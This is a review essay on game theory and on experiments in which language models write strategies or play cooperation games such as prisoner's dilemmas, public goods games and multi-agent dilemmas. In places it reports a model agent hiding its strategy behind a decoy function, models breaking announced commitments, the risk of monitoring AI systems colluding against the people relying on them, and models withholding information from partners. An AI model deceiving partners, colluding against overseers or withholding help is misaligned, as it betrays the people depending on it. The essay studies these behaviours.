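The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, two copies earn 3 each in a single round. If one author switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that author earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even without repetition. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz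 in 2004. Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) compares his result to the folk theorem, because reading code supports the same range of outcomes as repeating the game. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, as in the repeated game.

CliqueBot works like the handshakes that evolved in the computer tournaments, except that its users recognise each other without sacrificing any moves. It is just as exclusive, because it does not recognise a program that behaves identically but has one differently named variable.

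Researchers have proposed two ways around this. In one, described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the programs cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does every program further up the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5 per cent of the time and earns 1.20 on average, compared with the 3 it would earn by using the simulating program itself.

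The other solution uses proof instead of simulation. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a proof of limited length that the other program will cooperate with it. It cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only if it finds such a proof. When two copies meet, each must prove that the other will find a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If the programs can search for long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate.

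Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the partner but acts differently, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. For a single prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. In their experiments with simple hand-written programs, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led replicator dynamics to select more of it. They regard this as a possible danger, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other might cooperate against the people relying on them.

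Reading arbitrary code is much harder than comparing or simulating a few known programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Glass avoided code by writing nine strategies in ordinary language and having Claude Opus 4.6 interpret them. In each round, the model reads both strategies, and one player then either shares 60 points equally or keeps them all.

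The winning strategy shares with exactly those players who would share with it. Unconditional sharing came eighth and unconditional taking came last. The game made sharing attractive because Glass assumed that each further point is worth less to a player than the one before. A player therefore gained about five times as much from being shared with as it lost by sharing. One strategy took everything from unconditional sharers because such sharers support exploiters. Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, it keeps unconditional cooperators from drifting into a population.

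### Cooperative, deceptive and self-interested authors

Language models may now be able to read code well enough to play open-source games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave a range of models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right for 88 per cent of the strategies when their names and comments were removed, and for 84 per cent when nearly all names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Strategies that use chance were harder to predict.

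The task covers only part of what a player needs to know. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both count as cooperative there, but a player who wants to exploit its partner has to tell them apart.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs for two games. Every agent used Kimi-K2, an open-weight language model. One type of agent was told only to maximise its score. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent, but to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including through their code. Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while playing.

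The first game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The researchers then applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs between the three types. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting shares determined which type prevailed. Cooperative agents can therefore persist in this game, but the result doesn't show that they would displace deceptive ones.

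Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are both effective and easy to program. The Coin Game requires a program to account for positions and movements, and it has no equally familiar reciprocal strategy for a model to reproduce. To retaliate, a program would have to track who had taken which coins and then find a path to the opponent's coins. Consistent with this explanation, programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler over the ten rewrites, while those for the Coin Game became more complex for most of the experiment.

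If the explanation is right, cooperative aims are not enough when the model writing the strategy cannot turn them into a working defence. A more capable model might do better with the same aims, but the experiment could not test this because it used the same model for all the agents.

How much the open code contributed is also unclear. Programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of the ten rounds and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, since only about 10 per cent of the later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. But they mostly adapted between rounds and let their programs rely on the history of moves, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. To separate the effect of seeing the code from that of seeing past moves, the same agents would have to play with their code hidden.

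Deception brought little advantage, although some agents put effort into it. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule and planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move. In the plan, the agent told the programmer to describe the method as a slightly improved greedy rule and to hide it behind a decoy function. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but did not include the decoy.

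In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner sought a less fragile version of CliqueBot by asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, even if the code is not identical. Two agents wrote their programs independently and played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves and, after mutual cooperation, in 305 of 306 cases. Independently written programs can therefore cooperate without matching word for word. However, the prompt also recommended cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the code was hard to judge, so some of this cooperation may have had nothing to do with similarity.

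## Language models playing move by move

A language model can choose each move during play instead of writing a strategy in advance. Capability here means general reasoning ability, which differs between older and newer models and between models from different companies. In the experiments so far, language models usually survived among classic strategies but rarely did better than the best of them. When different models played each other, which one earned more depended on the game.

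### Seven evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Six started with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, a random player and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Before each move, a language model saw the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after the round, and up to 20 earlier rounds. The prompt told it to maximise its total score and to give its reasons before its move. The tournaments produced 31,949 decisions with stated reasons.

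The first four tournaments tested two generations of models: the basic GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the advanced GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each generation played one tournament in which matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and another in which the chance was 25 per cent. No match lasted more than 30 rounds. Two more tournaments tested the advanced models under harsher conditions. One raised the chance of ending to 75 per cent, and the other kept it at 10 per cent but put a random player back into the population in every phase, as a form of mutation.

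With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player yields more than always defecting only if the chance of another round is above one-half. Defection was therefore the better choice against such a player only in the tournament where matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round.

Each tournament had five phases, in which every player met every other. After a phase, the researchers divided each type's score per move by the average over all types, squared the result and multiplied the type's number of copies by that square. They rounded the new counts, then added or removed copies to restore the original population size.

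### Survival, scores and cooperation

The table shows how the two companies' models did in the first six tournaments. Each model started with two copies.

| Tournament | Final copies, Gemini / OpenAI | Points per move, Gemini / OpenAI | Cooperation, Gemini / OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 2 / 2 | 2.54 / 2.67 | 63% / 81% |
| Basic, 25% | 2 / 2 | 2.56 / 2.57 | 47% / 80% |
| Advanced, 10% | 2 / 3 | 2.79 / 2.80 | 85% / 88% |
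| Advanced, 25% | 2 / 2 | 2.72 / 2.66 | 77% / 87% |
| Advanced, 10% with mutation | 3 / 2 | 2.83 / 2.75 | 84% / 87% |
| Advanced, 75% | 16 / 0 | 2.21 / 2.17 | 2% / 96% |

The models' survival is weak evidence for Payne and Alloui-Cros's claim that they are highly competitive, because surviving was easy. Because of the rounding, a type with two copies kept exactly two if its score was between about 13 per cent below and 12 per cent above the average. In the advanced tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, every type, including the random player, stayed within this range, so the population never changed. The language models ranked between fourth and ninth of the twelve types by score.

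The advanced models scored higher than the basic ones, but each also faced a more cooperative rival model. OpenAI's score at 25 per cent rose from 2.57 to 2.66, while its rank fell from seventh to eighth. Each tournament ran only once, so a difference of one copy could easily be due to chance. Gemini has four final copies in the text's account of the mutation tournament but three in the accompanying table, and only three fits a population of 24.

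The Bayesian algorithm, a much simpler program, did better in long games. It considers four strategies its partner might be using (tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection), updates their probabilities after each move and plays the best response to the most likely one. It finished with seven copies in the advanced tournament at 10 per cent, more than any other type. Unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, it gives no weight to its partner's payoff, so this is some evidence that inferring a partner's strategy can succeed without cooperative aims. However, the field contained two of the four strategies it looks for, which may have helped it.

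The 75 per cent tournament gave the clearest result. Gemini defected almost every time and grew to 16 copies, while OpenAI never defected first and had disappeared by the third phase. The other eight survivors all used suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Three-quarters of matches ended after the first round, so a fixed rule that opened with defection could also survive. The two models' scores are close, probably because Gemini's average includes the late phases, when nearly everyone defected and earned 1 point, whereas OpenAI's covers only the early phases, when some agents still cooperated.

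Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the steady cooperation of OpenAI's models as a failure to adapt. This is fair for the 75 per cent tournament, but in the 25 per cent tournament cooperation was still the better choice against reciprocators.

### How the models treated defectors

The seventh tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian algorithm and the random player. The next table compares it with the earlier advanced tournament, which had the same 10 per cent chance of ending. The table shows how often each player cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first, as in a memory-one strategy.

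| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, among classic strategies | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini, among classic strategies | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| OpenAI, final contest | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini, final contest | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude, final contest | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| Bayesian algorithm, final contest | 100% | 4% | 48% | 4% |

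All the models nearly always continued mutual cooperation, so they differed mainly in what they did after a defection. Gemini rarely forgave, OpenAI forgave more often, and Claude cooperated in most rounds after a partner had exploited it. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat such profiles as strategic fingerprints. The order of the models is consistent, but their forgiveness rates depend heavily on their partners. OpenAI forgave three times as often in the final contest as among the classic strategies, although the model, the prompt and the chance of the match ending were the same. A model that sees the whole match may forgive one defection by a reliable partner and punish the tenth by a random one, and the forgiveness rates combine both cases.

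Claude's forgiveness would be risky against a constant defector, which the final contest did not include. If Claude always followed the probabilities in the table, it would cooperate with a constant defector in about 51 per cent of rounds. The defector would average 3.06 points a round, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The same defector would average 1.94 against OpenAI's profile and 1.57 against Gemini's.

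Gemini and the Bayesian algorithm finished with six copies each, Claude with five and OpenAI with three. The update rule probably exaggerates OpenAI's loss. Before the decisive phase there were four copies of Claude, five each of the Bayesian algorithm, Gemini and OpenAI, and one random player. If the random player earned 1.5 points per move and everyone else about 2.9, the formula would give five copies of Claude and six of each of the other three, which is three too many for a population of 20. The rule removes all three from the lowest-scoring type, however small the gap. If that type was OpenAI, the result would match the numbers the researchers report.

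### Do the stated reasons explain the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the stated reasons. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini's reasons referred to the likely length of the match in 146 of 148 cases and OpenAI's in 3 of 10. The researchers argue that the reasons drive the moves, because a model writes its reasons before its move and the move follows from them.

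Their best evidence comes from moves that fit a model's false statements better than they fit the facts. When Gemini made one of its rare cooperative moves in the 75 per cent tournament, it wrote that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure was 1.33. In another match, OpenAI's model cooperated after writing that its partner had always cooperated, although the partner had just defected.

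In other examples, the stated reasoning does not support the move. OpenAI's model cooperated to build trust, even though its reasoning mentioned a 75 per cent chance that the match would end, which weakens the case for building trust. A general tendency to cooperate could produce both the move and a plausible reason for it. To find out whether the stated reason affects the move, researchers would have to alter the reason and see whether the move changes.

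The models were also trained on a large literature about this game and may be recalling its advice. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that models trained on the same literature played differently and faced opponents that the literature does not cover. But different training could lead models to apply different parts of the same advice. Gemini's switch to defection follows a textbook rule as familiar as tit-for-tat, which is to defect when the game is likely to end soon. In this tournament, recalling that rule helps a model as much as working it out would, but recall may not help in a situation no textbook describes.

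### A tournament that counts wins

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, report a more favourable result, that language models did at least as well as the best classic strategies. They matched the models with 240 classic strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round.

Much of the difference could come from how the two studies define success. Singh and colleagues count wins and score margins, while Payne and Alloui-Cros use points per move. Tit-for-tat does badly on wins and margins even when it scores many points. A model that exploits weak opponents does well, and a field of 240 strategies offers more weak opponents than a field of ten. There was also no reproduction, so a model that did well never faced more copies of itself.

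The study by Singh and colleagues is weak evidence. They do not name the models they tested, and they contradict themselves on whether models adapt faster than people, a comparison that involved only ten participants. They also report a payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds. If this is an average per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperated that often could earn at most 3.38.

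The results may also depend on the prompt. The researchers tried several wordings and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, so their findings may not hold for other wordings. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the same wording for all models, which makes the comparison fairer, but the instruction to maximise the score may have changed how cooperative each model was.

### When different models meet

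Neither study shows in detail what happens when one model is outnumbered by another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Lie* with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick is the oldest of the three and generally the least capable, though the researchers do not rank them. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each combination. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move.

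The Diner's Dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma for several players, who each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. With five players, the expensive dish always earns a player 3.80 more than the cheap one, but everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. In the El Farol game, players who go to a bar each earn 10 if at most two of the five go and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay home earn nothing. In the other games, players contribute to a common pool, fish in a lake that may collapse, wait for someone to volunteer, or receive a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group.

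The table shows the single minority player's payoff minus the average payoff of the other four, when the minority player announces first. Payoff scales differ between games, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Minority among majority | Diner's | Common pool | Fishing | El Farol | Volunteer | Lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT | −1.55 | −0.23 | −0.11 | +1.71 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
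| Llama among Claude | −2.60 | −0.36 | −0.67 | +1.22 | −0.62 | +0.16 |
| GPT among Llama | +1.55 | +0.01 | +0.76 | +1.24 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Claude among Llama | +4.04 | +0.10 | +1.50 | +7.36 | +0.51 | −0.04 |
| Claude among GPT | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +3.66 | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| GPT among Claude | 0.00 | +0.34 | −0.57 | −1.93 | +0.12 | −0.05 |

A lone Llama player lost to GPT and Claude majorities in the Diner's Dilemma but did better than both in El Farol. A lone GPT player among Claude players did better than them in the common-pool game and worse in the fishing game. The study's text describes the El Farol gaps as smaller than 0.40, but its results show gaps of up to 8.51.

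One player can earn more than the others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, Llama players almost always stayed at home, so a lone Claude player among them could go to an empty bar. It earned 7.40 on average without reducing the Llama players' payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who orders an expensive dish raises everyone's bill.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama loses in the Diner's Dilemma because it treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. A simpler explanation is that Llama seems to cooperate in this game, by ordering the cheap dish, largely regardless of what others announce. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that a lone Llama player ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds among GPT players and 52 per cent among Claude players. The GPT players misled it with 79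 per cent of their announcements, but the Claude players with only 14 per cent. Llama therefore lost more to the Claude players, although they were more honest about ordering the expensive dish. In all-Llama groups, it usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one.

Llama players earned 2.99 each in all-Llama groups, while Claude players earned 2.00 each in all-Claude groups. A lone Claude player among Llama players earned 5.99, and a lone Llama player among Claude players earned 0.02. The four payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so if successful models spread, Claude would displace Llama and average payoffs would fall. A memory dilemma has the same structure, although the difference between these models is not one of memory.

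In the lowest-effort game, the change would go the other way. GPT players earned 0.62 among themselves, while a lone Claude player among them earned 1.45. Claude players earned 5.00 among themselves, while a lone GPT player among them earned 3.79. Claude would therefore displace GPT, and payoffs would rise. Shi and colleagues did not simulate such a process, and there is reason for caution because the gap reversed to +2.85 when two Llama players met three GPT players in the Diner's Dilemma. The study does not explain this reversal.

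How often the models lied also depended on the game. GPT broke 97 per cent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and 15 per cent in the lowest-effort game, while Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 62 per cent across the six games. In the combinations with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the deviations already appeared in the private plan. Shi and colleagues caution that these plans are generated text and may not reveal the process behind the move.

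### Do such games predict what deployed agents will do?

Some researchers doubt that more prisoner's dilemma experiments would reveal much about deployed agents. Real tasks rarely come with two labelled moves and known payoffs, and small changes in framing can alter a model's behaviour. Models may also behave differently when they notice a test, which is easy here because the prompts openly describe the game. Noticing could have changed how often the models in these studies defected or broke their announcements, but it probably did not make them uniformly well behaved, since Gemini defected in almost every round of one tournament and GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its announcements in one game.

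Cooperation can also result from a lack of skill. GPT-4o mini was instructed to maximise its score but kept cooperating in the 75 per cent tournament, where this lowered its score. A better reasoner with the same instructions might have defected. Researchers could instead measure separate properties, such as how well a model predicts its partner, keeps commitments or resists exploitation. They could test each property in many different tasks and then study how it affects groups of agents.

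Simple games are useful mainly because they can reveal weaknesses that only appear when different models interact. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick was the most successful model when each model played in groups of its own kind, and only mixed groups showed how much other models could gain from it. Simple games also have exact payoffs, so researchers can work out whether one type of agent could displace another and test their predictions. For example, if a model seems easy to exploit in separate tasks, they can predict that it will lose in a mixed group and then run the game to find out. These uses do not justify treating a cooperation rate from such a game as a forecast of how an agent will behave when it negotiates a contract.

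## Do more capable language models cooperate less?

Several studies report that language models with stronger reasoning cooperate less than simpler ones, but the evidence for a general decline is weak. Capability here again means general reasoning, although one study also varies how much history a model can see. Newer models defect more reliably when a game gives them no reason to cooperate, but they also make better use of arrangements that reward cooperation. Training and instructions often affect cooperation more than capability does.

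### Single games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Two players who name 5 earn 5 each, but one who switches to 4 earns 6. The same reasoning then leads both players down to 2.
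- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Sharing brings both 10 points, but the second player can keep everything and earn 20. A first player who expects this does not invest.
- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players can put a point into a common pool, which returns half a point to every player.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

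In games played only once, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 per cent of the time in the Public Goods Game. The newer models cooperated less, but defection was also the correct response to the prompt. GPT-4o's cooperation may not have been goodwill, because it sometimes identified the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

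### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

When the game is repeated, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Another round is likely enough that cooperating with a tit-for-tat player gives a higher expected payoff than defecting.

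Under reputation, players get new random partners every round and see what each partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how each partner's earlier partners behaved.

A mediator moves for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than choosing a move oneself, and two players who delegate earn 2 each instead of 1.

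A contract adds transfers of points between the players. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 1.5 points. The defector's payoff drops from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. The cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 1.5. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the partner does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

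The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | All six models | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
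| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.28 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.15 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population. Repetition, which unlike them needs no one to enforce it, did almost as well after selection. Selection reduced payoffs only when there was no mechanism, because it removed the models that still cooperated.

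GPT-4o cooperated most in games played once but earned the least when games were repeated or when players could use mediators or contracts. It often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was the best choice. A less capable model may therefore cooperate when doing so lowers its payoff and fail to cooperate when it would benefit.

The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash provide the cleanest test of how reasoning affects cooperation, because they are the same model. Their payoffs differed little relative to the margins of error. In this comparison, reasoning did not undermine cooperation and was not necessary for it.

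### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

In theory, reputation should encourage cooperation, because a player who defects today can expect its next partners to defect in return. The models did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they did not reward cooperation enough. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

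When partners change, it is also harder to tell selfish defection from punishment. The fuller record should help, but average payoffs were slightly lower with it, by an amount within the margin of error. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58 per cent of the models' stated reasons under reputation, and reciprocity appeared in none. Tewolde and colleagues did sometimes find reciprocity in the reasons given under repetition.

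Under reputation, models other than the two Gemini versions defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first-round moves in the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, which gave players bad records from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if the models were calculating future benefits.

### An equilibrium need not be cooperative

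Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, though mechanisms that depend on future rounds require those rounds to be likely enough. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, so better reasoning may lead agents to an equilibrium in which they don't cooperate.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which reasoning agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, meaning that no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The agents play indefinitely and see every move. Each updates its beliefs about the others' strategies, draws one possibility from those beliefs, and plays a best response to it. The proof requires the initial beliefs to give some weight to what the other players will actually do, and it excludes certain games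 without a stable pair of moves.

The equilibrium that agents reach can depend on their initial beliefs. Suppose an agent in CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks its partner plays either tit-for-tat or constant defection, and must choose between the same two strategies. Over the whole game, tit-for-tat earns 10 points against tit-for-tat and 4 against constant defection, while constant defection earns 7 and 5 against the same strategies. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better choice only if the agent thinks the probability that its partner plays tit-for-tat is above one-quarter. If two agents both think the probability is lower than that, they will defect, see their expectations confirmed and keep defecting.

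How far ahead an agent plans also matters. Kang proves that agents that predict only their partner's next move and respond to it approach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To cooperate out of self-interest, an agent must also consider how its move will affect later rounds. Kang's simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, agreed with these predictions, but the theorem does not show that every reasoning model meets its conditions.

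### Free-riding among reasoning models

The best-known evidence that reasoning harms cooperation comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to its group's pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and the group's members shared it equally. If all seven were in one group, a copy got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed.

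Before contributing, each player chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Punishing a free-rider is itself a dilemma, because the punisher spends a token while everyone benefits from the free-rider's better behaviour. The prompt gave the models the rules but no goal.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Chose the sanctioning group |
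|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The four models without special reasoning training contributed more than all the reasoning models. In the human experiment that the game was based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens. The prompt did not ask for selfish play, so an instruction to maximise one's own score cannot explain the free-riding.

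In contrast, o3-mini, the only model in the study with adjustable reasoning effort, contributed more at higher effort. But its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round, which is less than the 40 that each player would get if everyone free-rode. The ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88, so more reasoning may have made the interaction more hostile, and punishment probably explains part of the drop in payoff.

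The comparison between reasoning models and the others is less clear, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than their reasoning. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort also appear to come from one run each, because every percentage for them matches a whole number of the 105 decisions in a single run, and neither has a standard deviation for its average payoff per round.

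### Refusing to help or failing to help

Free-riding earns a player more in a public goods game, so selfish reasoning can explain it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a setting without this incentive. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for pieces and send copies without losing anything. The prompt told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, although an agent's own revenue came only from its own tasks.

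An agent could fail to send what others needed, or fail to request the right pieces and submit finished tasks. To separate these failures, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. When the system answered all the requests, they only had to ask and submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of what a simple cooperative program achieved.

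| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95 per cent when help arrived automatically. Without that automatic help, it did badly because its copies did not send one another enough information. GPT-4.1-mini had trouble with both the work and the sharing of information. A cooperation rate alone would not distinguish these two failures.

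The remedies support the distinction between lacking competence and withholding information. Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence. A small payment for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, so they had already been able to share. Yadav and colleagues also found deliberate withholding in the models' private notes, although the notes may be justifications for a choice rather than its cause.

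o3-mini's results do not fit a simple refusal to help. The model answered 95 per cent of requests when its copies made them, but completed only 17 per cent of the possible tasks when the system made the requests automatically. In every round, the system sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece. The number of requests or the way they arrived may have affected how the model responded.

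Across eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with the number of completed tasks (r = 0.16). The researchers measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare their answers. With only eight models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study does not rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. It also shows that a capable model can fail to help even when it loses nothing by helping.

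### When a longer history reduces cooperation

In the mathematical models, longer memory usually supported cooperation when everyone had it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that it often made language models cooperate less. Seven open-weight models played versions of CoopEval's four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. The researchers told each model that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked it to maximise its long-run payoff.

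In the prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1 per cent of rounds when shown one past round and 25.3 per cent when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 100 per cent. They also cooperated at least 99.9 per cent of the time with no history, so their cooperation did not depend on what their partner had done. When they had to reason first, their cooperation depended on whether they were shown a history. Without one, Gemma cooperated 2.7 per cent of the time and Llama 36 per cent, but both returned to 100 per cent when shown a single round.

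In other cases, reasoning had very different effects. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model and game | Reasoning, 2 rounds | Reasoning, 80 rounds | No reasoning, 2 rounds | No reasoning, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1 | 20.6 | 96.8 | 25.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 92.7 | 7.3 | 90.6 | 1.6 |
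| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 50.8 | 6.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods Game | 74.0 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |

With reasoning, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent at every history length of two rounds or more in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues count the other 18 as cases of a "memory curse", although some declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game, for example, fell from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent.

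Removing the written reasoning often reduced the problem. With 80 rounds of history, models cooperated more without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, less in 4 and equally in 7. Some of the no-reasoning runs with three rounds of history may have included reasoning by mistake. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma without reasoning never contributed at any other history length, but at three rounds it contributed 79.2 per cent of the time, close to its 71.0 per cent with reasoning. Several other models show similar jumps.

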